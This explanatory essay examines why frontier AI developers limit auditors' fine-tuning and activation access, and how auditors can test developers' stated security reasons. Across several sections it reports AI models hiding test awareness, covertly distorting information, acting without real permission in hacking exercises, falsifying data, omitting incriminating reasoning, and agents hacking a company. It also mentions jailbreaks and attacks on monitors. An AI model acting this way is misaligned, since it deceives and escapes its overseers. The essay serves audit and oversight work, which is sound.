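# Why frontier AI developers resist giving auditors fine-tuning and internals access

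## What auditors ask for and what they get

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before releasing a model, many of them let outside bodies test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who run it. An auditor is any outside body that does such testing or checks a developer's safety claims, whether a company such as the security firm Irregular, a non-profit such as METR, or a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

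Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and auditors can examine and modify those freely. The dispute concerns closed models, which stay on machines the developer controls. Auditors can use a closed model only through the developer's interface, which in most cases lets them only send text and read the replies. Auditors have also asked to train the model on data they choose (fine-tuning access) and to read or change the numbers inside it (internals access). "Deep access" means either or both.

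### Weights, activations and the rest

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

A toy language model might have only three weights. If it receives a dangerous request as the number 2, it multiplies 2 by its first weight, 3, to get 6. It then multiplies 6 by its second weight, 0.5, to score the token "Sorry", and by its third, 0.2, to score the token "Sure". The scores are 3.0 and 1.2, which a standard formula converts into probabilities of about 86% and 14%.

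The weights are 3, 0.5 and 0.2. The model learned them in training, and they stay the same between requests. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The 6 is an activation, a number the model computes anew for each input. The raw scores, 3.0 and 1.2, are logits. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. In this model, the logit for "Sure" rises by 6 for every unit added to its weight, so raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the logit from 1.2 to 1.8.

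Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples with the desired answers, using gradients to adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to produce them. If fine-tuning changed the weight behind "Sure" to 0.6 and left the others alone, the logit for "Sure" would reach 3.6 and its probability 65%, so a model that had mostly refused would mostly comply. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of new ones alongside them.

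An auditor who sees only replies gets "Sorry" about six times in seven, and has to repeat the request many times to estimate how often the model complies. An auditor who can see the logits can get the 14% compliance rate from a single request. An auditor who can also change the activation, which researchers call steering, can set it from 6 to zero. Both scores then fall to zero, and the model is equally likely to refuse or comply.

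Real models do this on a far larger scale. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their best models, so the calculations here use a hypothetical one with round numbers. This "example model" has 1 trillion weights of one byte each, uses 100 billion of them per token, and computes 10,000 activations per layer.

### Three levels of access

Software testers call a system a black, grey or white box depending on how much of its inside they can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adapts these categories into three access levels for AI auditors, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

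| Access level | What the auditor can reach | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, including those of unfinished versions and of a helpful-only model; the model's raw reasoning; a switch to turn safety filters off | Search for dangerous answers, estimate what the model can do when it does not refuse, and read the reasoning for signs that it is holding back |
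| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, without content filters; token probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens; the safety filters' verdicts | Train the model to bring out abilities that prompts miss, measure rare behaviour from fewer runs, and aim tests at weak spots in the filters |
| AL3, white-box | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines mathematically; the safety filters themselves | Use gradients to find inputs that break the model, look for hidden knowledge or deception in the activations, and change them to see what happens |

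A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the working a model writes out before its answer. Developers often hide it from ordinary users or show them only a summary.

The levels also include information and testing time. Even AL1, the lowest, includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), an outline of what the training data covered, and at least 20 business days of testing. A developer that provides a helpful-only model for one week falls short of AL1. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They call AL3 experimental, and in January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

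The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are not used consistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts all fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Their later paper also lists some activations as grey-box in its general scheme but omits them from AL2. When a developer declines "white-box access", it is therefore useful to ask which operation it is declining.

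### A copy, a training run or a reading

Three quite different requests go by the name of deep access.

An auditor may want **a copy of the weights**. Once the files leave the developer's machines, the auditor can run the model, retrain it and examine its internals without asking anyone. The developer has no technical way to get the copy back. For the example model, the copy is a one-terabyte file that fits on a single consumer disk.

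With **hosted fine-tuning**, the auditor sends training examples to the developer, which trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights there. The auditor can then prompt the modified model, which may lack the original's safeguards, but only through the developer's interface. OpenAI has already offered customers fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in this way.

**Hosted reading or steering of activations** involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so no modified model remains after the session. To read activations, the auditor specifies a text and a layer, and receives either the activations or only a result computed from them, such as a score for how strongly the model represents that it is being lied to. To steer, the auditor instructs the developer's machines to strengthen or suppress a pattern of activations while the model answers. In the example model, one layer's activations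 over a 1,000-token answer are 10 million numbers, or 20 megabytes at two bytes each. That is one fifty-thousandth of the size of the weights.

Casper and colleagues make this separation in their proposal for "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run whatever processes they like on a model but not copy its parameters. They reviewed the auditing techniques that need a model's internals, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning, and found that all of them work under this arrangement. Some risk remains, because the numbers returned to auditors can reveal something about the model. But auditors mostly ask to fine-tune models and inspect their internals, and objections to releasing the weights don't apply to either request.

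In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), for example, Apollo Research, an evaluator specialising in AI deception, asks for raw reasoning, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards and intermediate activations. If a developer steers its own model during safety tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have equivalent control. It does not ask for a copy of the weights, and it expects the sensitive work to take place in protected, isolated environments.

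### What deep access adds

The general argument for giving auditors more than prompt access is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive. A black-box test can therefore prove that a failure exists but reveals little about failures it did not trigger. Casper and colleagues argued that each form of deep access eases this problem in its own way. Gradients show an attacker which change to an input brings the model closer to failing, while a black-box tester has to guess. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time were found using gradients on open models and then transferred to the closed ones. Fine-tuning tests whether an ability is absent or merely suppressed, which matters because researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

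Their case for reading activations rests on an example about flattery. An auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics can prompt it and look for pandering in the conversations. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and is unlikely to act on it. Prompts alone rarely provide this kind of evidence that a model doesn't pander.

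The paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, that human testers writing prompts by hand remain among the best attackers, and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. It also predates auditors' biggest current problem, which is that models detect when they are being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, measured this effect in the reasoning model o3 by counting covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison with a higher starting rate, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who relied on the 13.2% figure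 would have understated the behaviour by almost half.

That experiment required editing the model's reasoning and having the model continue from the edited text, which standard black-box interfaces do not allow. It did not require fine-tuning or access to activations, so the o3 figures support letting auditors edit reasoning, but only indirectly support giving them deeper access.

The stronger evidence for access to activations comes from a developer. Anthropic analysed the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and included the results in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. Its researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers derived from contrasting sets of prompts, and a tool that translates activations into words. By Apollo Research's account, these methods found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced it in 0.8%. An auditor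 limited to the written reasoning would have missed most of it. Anthropic also suppressed the patterns linked to test awareness, in Mythos Preview and in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An auditor would need permission to read activations to repeat the first analysis, and permission to change them to repeat the suppression experiment.

The 6.5% figure has an unknown error, because a probe estimates what a model represents and can be wrong. Apollo Research also sells evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access. But the underlying work was Anthropic's own, and a developer has little reason to exaggerate how much its model hides.

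Fine-tuning has produced fewer new quantitative results on closed frontier models, partly because outsiders seldom get to try it. A helpful-only model can partly substitute for it, since the auditor doesn't have to train away refusals. But the developer makes that model, and the auditor has to trust that the developer removed refusals thoroughly. Testing it also doesn't establish whether training in a specialist field would bring out more skill.

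### What auditors receive in late 2026

The broadest record of current practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which draws on system cards and companies' survey answers. The deepest access OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 was to a helpful-only or base model (one without the later safety training), with visible reasoning for evaluators who required it. Meta's deepest access for Muse Spark was also to a helpful-only or base model. Google DeepMind gave testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro the ordinary interface with safety filters off. Anthropic gave UK AISI pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7, with full reasoning for the misalignment tests. The index has no details for xAI's Grok 4.1, and it lists no outside pre-release testing for the Chinese developers or Mistral.

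No company's entry mentions fine-tuning or activations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an earlier round of the same exercise, also covered nothing deeper than helpful-only and base models. The two rounds agree on what companies usually offer, but both rely on what companies chose to disclose, so they could have missed confidential arrangements. Auditors are known to have had deeper access in a few cases.

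More recent documents fit the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only an automated message, and went ahead. UK AISI used the model's raw reasoning, which showed that in some of those cases Astra knew the message was automated. Apollo Research had three days to test the model and could see its reasoning on two of them. Neither account mentions fine-tuning or activations.

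Apollo's results show how little auditors can conclude from such a short window of access. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo could not compare the two models' test awareness because it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

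Most auditors get no deeper access than a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra leaves incriminating information out of its reasoning more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and can accomplish more without writing any reasoning. The company concluded that auditing techniques must go beyond the chain of thought, and it is investigating monitors that read activations.

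Auditors also get little time. The blogger miclchen compiled published testing windows in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and spot checks, so individual entries should be treated with some caution. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, in July 2026, described similar time pressure. Several testers often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap.

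Auditors also don't always see the product that goes on sale. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past safeguards, in six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration.

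All of this access is at the developer's discretion. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side", and he attributed the short access windows and limited interfaces to that dependence. A developer that grants access to one model may withhold it for the next. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic did have METR test that generation of models. eWeek could not say why Anthropic treated UK AISI differently the second time.

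## Finding out what was refused and why

A system card lists the access that outside testers had, but seldom the access they asked for and didn't get. If fine-tuning isn't listed, the developer may have refused it, or the auditor may never have asked for it or may have run out of time. Anyone judging a refusal first needs to establish that a request was refused and what the refusal covered.

A useful request specifies the operation (training the model, reading its activations or changing them), the model version, the machines that will do the work, and the data the auditor will take away. A vague request for "deeper access" or "white-box access" is likely to get a vague answer.

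### What developers have put in writing

The most general statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that members use or have considered. It says that auditors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers should protect sensitive intellectual property such as training data and model weights. What is necessary depends on the job: an auditor who repeats the developer's tests may need the model and documentation of the methods, while one who applies new methods usually needs more hands-on work. Even then, the Forum says, a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, though a version with limited safety training may help. It also expects auditors to prove that they can handle privileged access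 responsibly before they get it.

These principles clearly count against giving an auditor a copy of the weights. They don't rule out hosted fine-tuning or hosted reading of activations, because the weights stay with the developer. The Forum's closest objection is that repeating a developer's tests exactly may be infeasible if the techniques would reveal sensitive information or depend on infrastructure the company cannot securely share.

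"Minimum necessary" also doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, an auditor looking for a problem nobody suspects yet will struggle to justify access in advance.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out a similar rule in more detail. By default, outside testers get models that OpenAI intends to release and information it intends to publish. When a test requires more, OpenAI provides "deeper access, such as to helpful-only models or non-public information", under strict security measures that it does not specify. For GPT-5, it gave testers early versions of the model, selected internal results, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the raw chain of thought. Where necessary, it also agreed not to retain data from the tests.

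Neither fine-tuning nor activations appear among the things OpenAI gave to outsiders. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning for harmful uses itself and had outsiders review the method. It said that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That explanation covers large, worst-case training runs, but not a small fine-tuning job on a closed model or a reading of its activations.

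Anthropic has gone further than the Forum's minimum. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it said that it could not make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, such as compute and training information. It therefore gives evaluators "deep access to our information" and has them publish evidence and conclusions. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

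Here "deep access" means access to information. Anthropic's reasons explain why the public can't see that information, but not why an auditor couldn't fine-tune Claude or read its activations. An older remark comes closer to a reason for limiting access. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had described its early work with METR as requiring "significant science and engineering support on our end". Anthropic had not explained why. Stein-Perlman could see why deep access might be hard to engineer, but not why ordinary access through the developer's interface would be.

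The same post gives the clearest early example of Google DeepMind limiting access. The company shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups before release, but only with safety training, and it did not let them fine-tune the models. Stein-Perlman recorded no explanation. Google DeepMind's safety framework at the time promised only to explore how to involve independent third parties. Google later supported a study of the risks of third-party access by the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). The paper states that its views do not necessarily represent Google's, so it can't be taken as the company's position.

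We can learn more from what Google and Meta have done than from their policies. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. This shows that Google and Meta will let an outsider test unreleased models. We don't know from this why either would withhold access to fine-tuning or activations, so we have to rely on the Forum's shared principles in place of an explanation.

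There is even less evidence about xAI. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI. xAI's absence could be due to a refusal, a lack of interest on either side, or METR's limited staff.

Some companies have also accepted the access terms in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that this access can include a model's internal components and versions without safeguards "where appropriate", but that the code doesn't define appropriate access. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories can still refuse a request for deep access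 by arguing that it isn't appropriate, but they have accepted that access to internals is sometimes appropriate.

None of these statements explains why a developer would refuse to let an auditor fine-tune a closed model or read its activations through hosted access. Any explanation of such a refusal is therefore an inference unless the developer has privately told the auditor its reason.

The best evidence for that inference comes from workshops that Hurel and colleagues held in late 2025. Their study drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. It describes companies' main worries as leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model. It lists risks including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that outlasts the test. Hurel and colleagues think fear of such risks may be holding back outside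 testing in general. The study is good evidence of what worries people in the field, but it can't show which worry led to a particular refusal.

Developers may never put some of their reasons in an official document. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post recalled asking someone at one of the labs about outside evaluators and being told that they were very slow and that the lab was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. The remark is anonymous and secondhand, so it is weak evidence, but a developer that held that view of outside evaluators would have little reason to spend engineers' time on deep access or to explain publicly why it didn't.

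### Testing a stated reason

Suppose an auditor asks to train an unreleased model on 2,000 chemistry questions with answers. The training would run on the developer's machines, and the auditor would then prompt the modified model to see whether training had brought out abilities that prompting alone had not revealed. The developer declines "for security reasons".

That phrase could refer to a serious danger or to nothing in particular. An auditor, a regulator, or a board member who has to approve the refusal can ask four questions to help tell which.

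### By what steps would the harm happen?

In the chemistry example, an intruder might steal the auditor's login and find the modified model still running. The intruder would then have to avoid detection long enough to get instructions for a weapon, and those instructions would have to be better than what they could find elsewhere.

Laying out the objection this way gives the two sides something to work on. For example, if the developer deletes the modified model as soon as the test ends, an intruder who gets in later won't find it. The list also shows that an intruder using the auditor's login would not get the weights, because the login allows submitting training data and prompts but not downloading files. If the developer claims that a stolen login would lead to stolen weights, it needs to explain how. Otherwise, the objection probably applies to a different request, one for a copy of the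 model.

Stolen logins are a realistic risk to consider first. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

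The stolen key worked only for public models, so the thieves gained only access they could have bought. A key to the modified chemistry model would have been worth much more. A developer that cites METR's incidents has good evidence that an auditor's key can be stolen, but it still has to show what a thief could have reached with the access it refused to give.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If an attack needs four steps, and each has an even chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. That risk may be tolerable for a lesser harm, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands. The developer may also have a sound reason to be vague, since a full answer could reveal a weak point in its defences. A regulator can offer to hear that answer in confidence, but an auditor without legal powers may have to accept a partial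 one.

### Who already has equal access?

If the developer already lets comparable people, such as employees, contractors or paying customers, do what the auditor wants to do, it has accepted much of the risk. The comparison works only if they perform the same operation on a similar model under similar controls. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a released model through a commercial service usually has to use training data that passes a content filter, but the chemistry auditor would need that filter turned off.

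When a developer refuses an auditor access that its employees have, the rules for employees can show the auditor which conditions to meet. If employees may fine-tune the model only on company laptops and after a background check, the auditor can offer to do the same. But the employees' access may be too lax. A developer that lets 500 employees use a dangerous model might do better to cut that number than to add a few auditors.

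A few outsiders have had much more access than usual. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In October 2026 METR also published a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, after testing the system with Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study of versions of o3. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

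| Case | What the outsiders worked with | Fine-tuning, activations or weights | Who ran it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data on training, compute and benchmarks; forecasts; about 15 interviews | None mentioned | METR staff, analysing data from Anthropic | No payment, but free tokens; Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
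| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published October 2026 | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | None mentioned in METR's summary | One employee of each non-profit | Three weeks of testing; METR published the findings |
| Apollo Research with OpenAI, published July 2026 | Versions of o3 from one training run without safety training | Fine-tuning | The two organisations together | Joint research rather than an audit |
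| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Each other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed | None | Each company tested the other's models | Each published its own results |

METR's work at Anthropic went deepest into commercially sensitive information. Anthropic shared metrics on each stage of training, the computing power it used in each domain, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks.

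Anthropic had called compute and training information too sensitive to publish, but it let METR see some of it. After that, it would be hard for the company to argue that no outsider may see its commercial secrets. It could still argue that it needs control over what outsiders publish, since it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The assessment offers much less support for a request for fine-tuning access. METR interpreted numbers that Anthropic had produced, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could, without contradicting itself, show METR a forecast for its next model and refuse to let METR train that model on dangerous chemistry.

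OpenAI let two outsiders spend three weeks compiling a list of gaps in its monitoring system, even though such a list would help anyone who wanted to misuse the company's agents unnoticed. Anthropic had done something similar. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. A developer that refuses all deep access on the grounds that outsiders can't be trusted with security details now has to explain why two competitors decided otherwise.

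OpenAI also let outsiders in after a real incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. According to METR's account, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions except those noted in the text. The visit was long enough to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so it is a useful precedent for access on the developer's premises, though not for training a model there.

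The o3 study comes closest to what auditors ask for. Højmark and colleagues took versions of the model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, in which it practised tasks and a grader rewarded the better attempts. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

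Instilling those beliefs meant fine-tuning a frontier developer's closed model, in versions without safety training and with an outside evaluator taking part. The design did not require OpenAI to hand over the weights. The study is the best counterexample to any developer's claim that fine-tuning with an outsider is impossible.

It is less useful as a precedent for audits, because OpenAI was a partner in the research and had a say in what the study did. An auditor needs to be able to choose the training data without the developer's approval and report results the developer dislikes. The experiment also put fewer current secrets at risk than one on an unreleased model would, because OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared.

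The tests Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models are a good argument for switching off safety filters during tests. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, even though a direct competitor has more reason than any auditor to copy a model. But the models were already on sale, and each company used the other's through a developer interface. Neither gave the other access to fine-tuning or activations, so the tests are not evidence about either.

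None of the four cases is comparable to reading activations. The people with equal access are the developer's own staff, such as the Anthropic researchers who searched Claude Mythos Preview's internals for signs that it knew it was being tested. An auditor who wants to repeat that work has to ask what those researchers are allowed to do that an outsider on the same premises, with the same equipment, is not.

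### Which safeguard would change the answer?

If a developer names the safeguard it would need, the auditor knows what to provide. In the chemistry example, the developer might agree to the test if the auditor's staff work in its offices and it can delete the modified model the same evening. The auditor can then decide whether the test is worth the cost of travel.

In their published statements, the Frontier Model Forum asks for data-handling rules, confidentiality agreements and access controls, and OpenAI asks for strict security measures. Neither sets a standard that an auditor could meet and then cite as grounds for access.

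Some safeguards would protect the developer but ruin the test. If a filter removed every dangerous question from the 2,000 chemistry examples, the modified model would be safer, but the auditor would learn nothing about whether training can bring out dangerous skill. Other safeguards may be more than some auditors can provide. A large company might build a secure facility for a single project, but a small non-profit could not, so a developer that insists on one is effectively refusing the non-profit access. An auditor should check whether a proposed safeguard interrupts one of the steps to harm and whether the test would still work with it in place.

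Sometimes the developer replies that no safeguard would be enough. This can be true, because an auditor who learns a valuable training method can't unlearn it, whatever the contract requires. But if the stated danger is an intruder using the modified model, limiting how long the model exists should reduce that danger. A developer that rejects every such limit without saying why probably has some other concern.

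### Does the refusal stand once the auditor offers that safeguard?

If the developer agrees once the auditor has met its condition, the stated reason was probably the real one. If it then gives another reason, the first was at most part of why it refused.

A reason that the developer raises late may still be legitimate. In a large company, the lawyers may not look at a request, and nobody may estimate the engineering work, until the security team has approved it. It helps to ask at the start for every reason, and to ask who in the company has reviewed the request. The auditor also has to be able to carry out what it offers, because a promise to work on the developer's premises proves little if the auditor has nobody to send.

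Even a change of mind can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's dealings with METR show. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material. A year later, the terms for some reviews were still narrow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on an internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For an ordinary pre-release test, of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

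The arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 was much broader. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reported that they had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

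Confidentiality was Anthropic's stated concern, and the new terms address it directly. METR's staff work on machines that Anthropic provides, and Anthropic can withhold certain details from publication. These measures may have removed the real obstacle to access. But Anthropic might have granted the same access without them, because it had promised stronger outside assessment in September and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

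The sequence would reveal more for fine-tuning or activations, which the October announcement does not mention. METR now has people on Anthropic's premises, using Anthropic's equipment, under terms that let Anthropic protect its secrets. If METR asked to read a model's activations there and Anthropic declined, Anthropic could not easily cite the risk of sensitive data leaving the company and would have to give a more specific reason.

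## Testing the fear that model weights will be stolen

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money, computing power and research, and most of what the developer gets from that investment is in a file of weights. In a May 2025 statement about protecting Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the weights "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability". Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't get the copy back.

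Each auditor who gets a copy of the weights adds staff whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten, logins that hackers could steal, and computers that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A small non-profit would struggle to match that. If each of ten auditors independently had a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%.

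This is a strong argument against handing out copies, but much of it doesn't carry over to hosted access.

### The access and risk matrix

The most systematic attempt to rate these risks is a matrix that Hurel and colleagues published through RUSI in May 2026. They developed it with Google's support in three online workshops, one each on the risks, the kinds of access that carry them, and ways to reduce them.

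The matrix covers seven types of access: prompting the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, seeing its configuration, seeing its training and evaluation data, using the tools connected to it, and reaching the computers it runs on. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are the ratings for prompting and for the two types that make up internals access:

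| Risk | Prompting | Reading internals | Changing internals, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of how it works | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
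| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | Not applicable | High |

The matrix's high theft rating is little help in judging a request to read activations, though a developer could cite it as a reason to refuse one. The matrix puts activations and weights in the same row, and the theft it describes there is mainly direct copying of the weights, which an auditor who can read activations but not weights can't do. The rating is relevant when an auditor asks for the weight files.

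The matrix gives fine-tuning the same theft rating as ordinary prompting, though the methods of theft differ. Someone who can only prompt the model could train an imitation on its replies, while someone with write access might take the modified weights. A developer that lets millions of people prompt its model therefore can't use this matrix to argue that theft is a reason to refuse fine-tuning in particular. The matrix gives more support to the worry that someone will tamper with the model or misuse a modified version.

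Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and warn that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real-world examples don't necessarily come from outside testing. They considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so the ratings don't cover government bodies such as UK AISI. A high rating means that the access would greatly help someone who attempted an attack, not that an attack is likely.

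The first recommendation on the summary page of Hurel and colleagues' study is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, and they do not present the matrix as a case for refusing access. The defences they suggest against theft include environments that block data export, which is close to what auditors mean by hosted access.

### What has leaked so far

The best-known leak of weights through outsiders began in February 2023, when Meta sent LLaMA, a language model it was developing, to approved external researchers. Someone then published the full model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The case shows that vetting recipients is not enough protection once they have copies. It is much weaker evidence about hosted access, because Meta had sent out the files itself and nobody needed to break into its systems.

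Data contractors have exposed other kinds of material. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that a contractor had left a folder open to anyone that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues note that there was no evidence of malicious use. In April 2026 Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. No one has reported that either case involved weights, but leaked details about a developer's systems can help an intruder find a model.

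That may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that information from the Mercor breach helped the group work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment. It did not confirm the break-in at the time, but the group had supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

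This is the most relevant case so far for a developer worried about auditors. Credentials issued for evaluation work apparently gave strangers access to one of the world's most closely guarded models. They used the model, but none of these reports indicates that they obtained its weights. They also got in through the kind of access that developers already give auditors, so the case is no better an argument against deep access than against ordinary testing.

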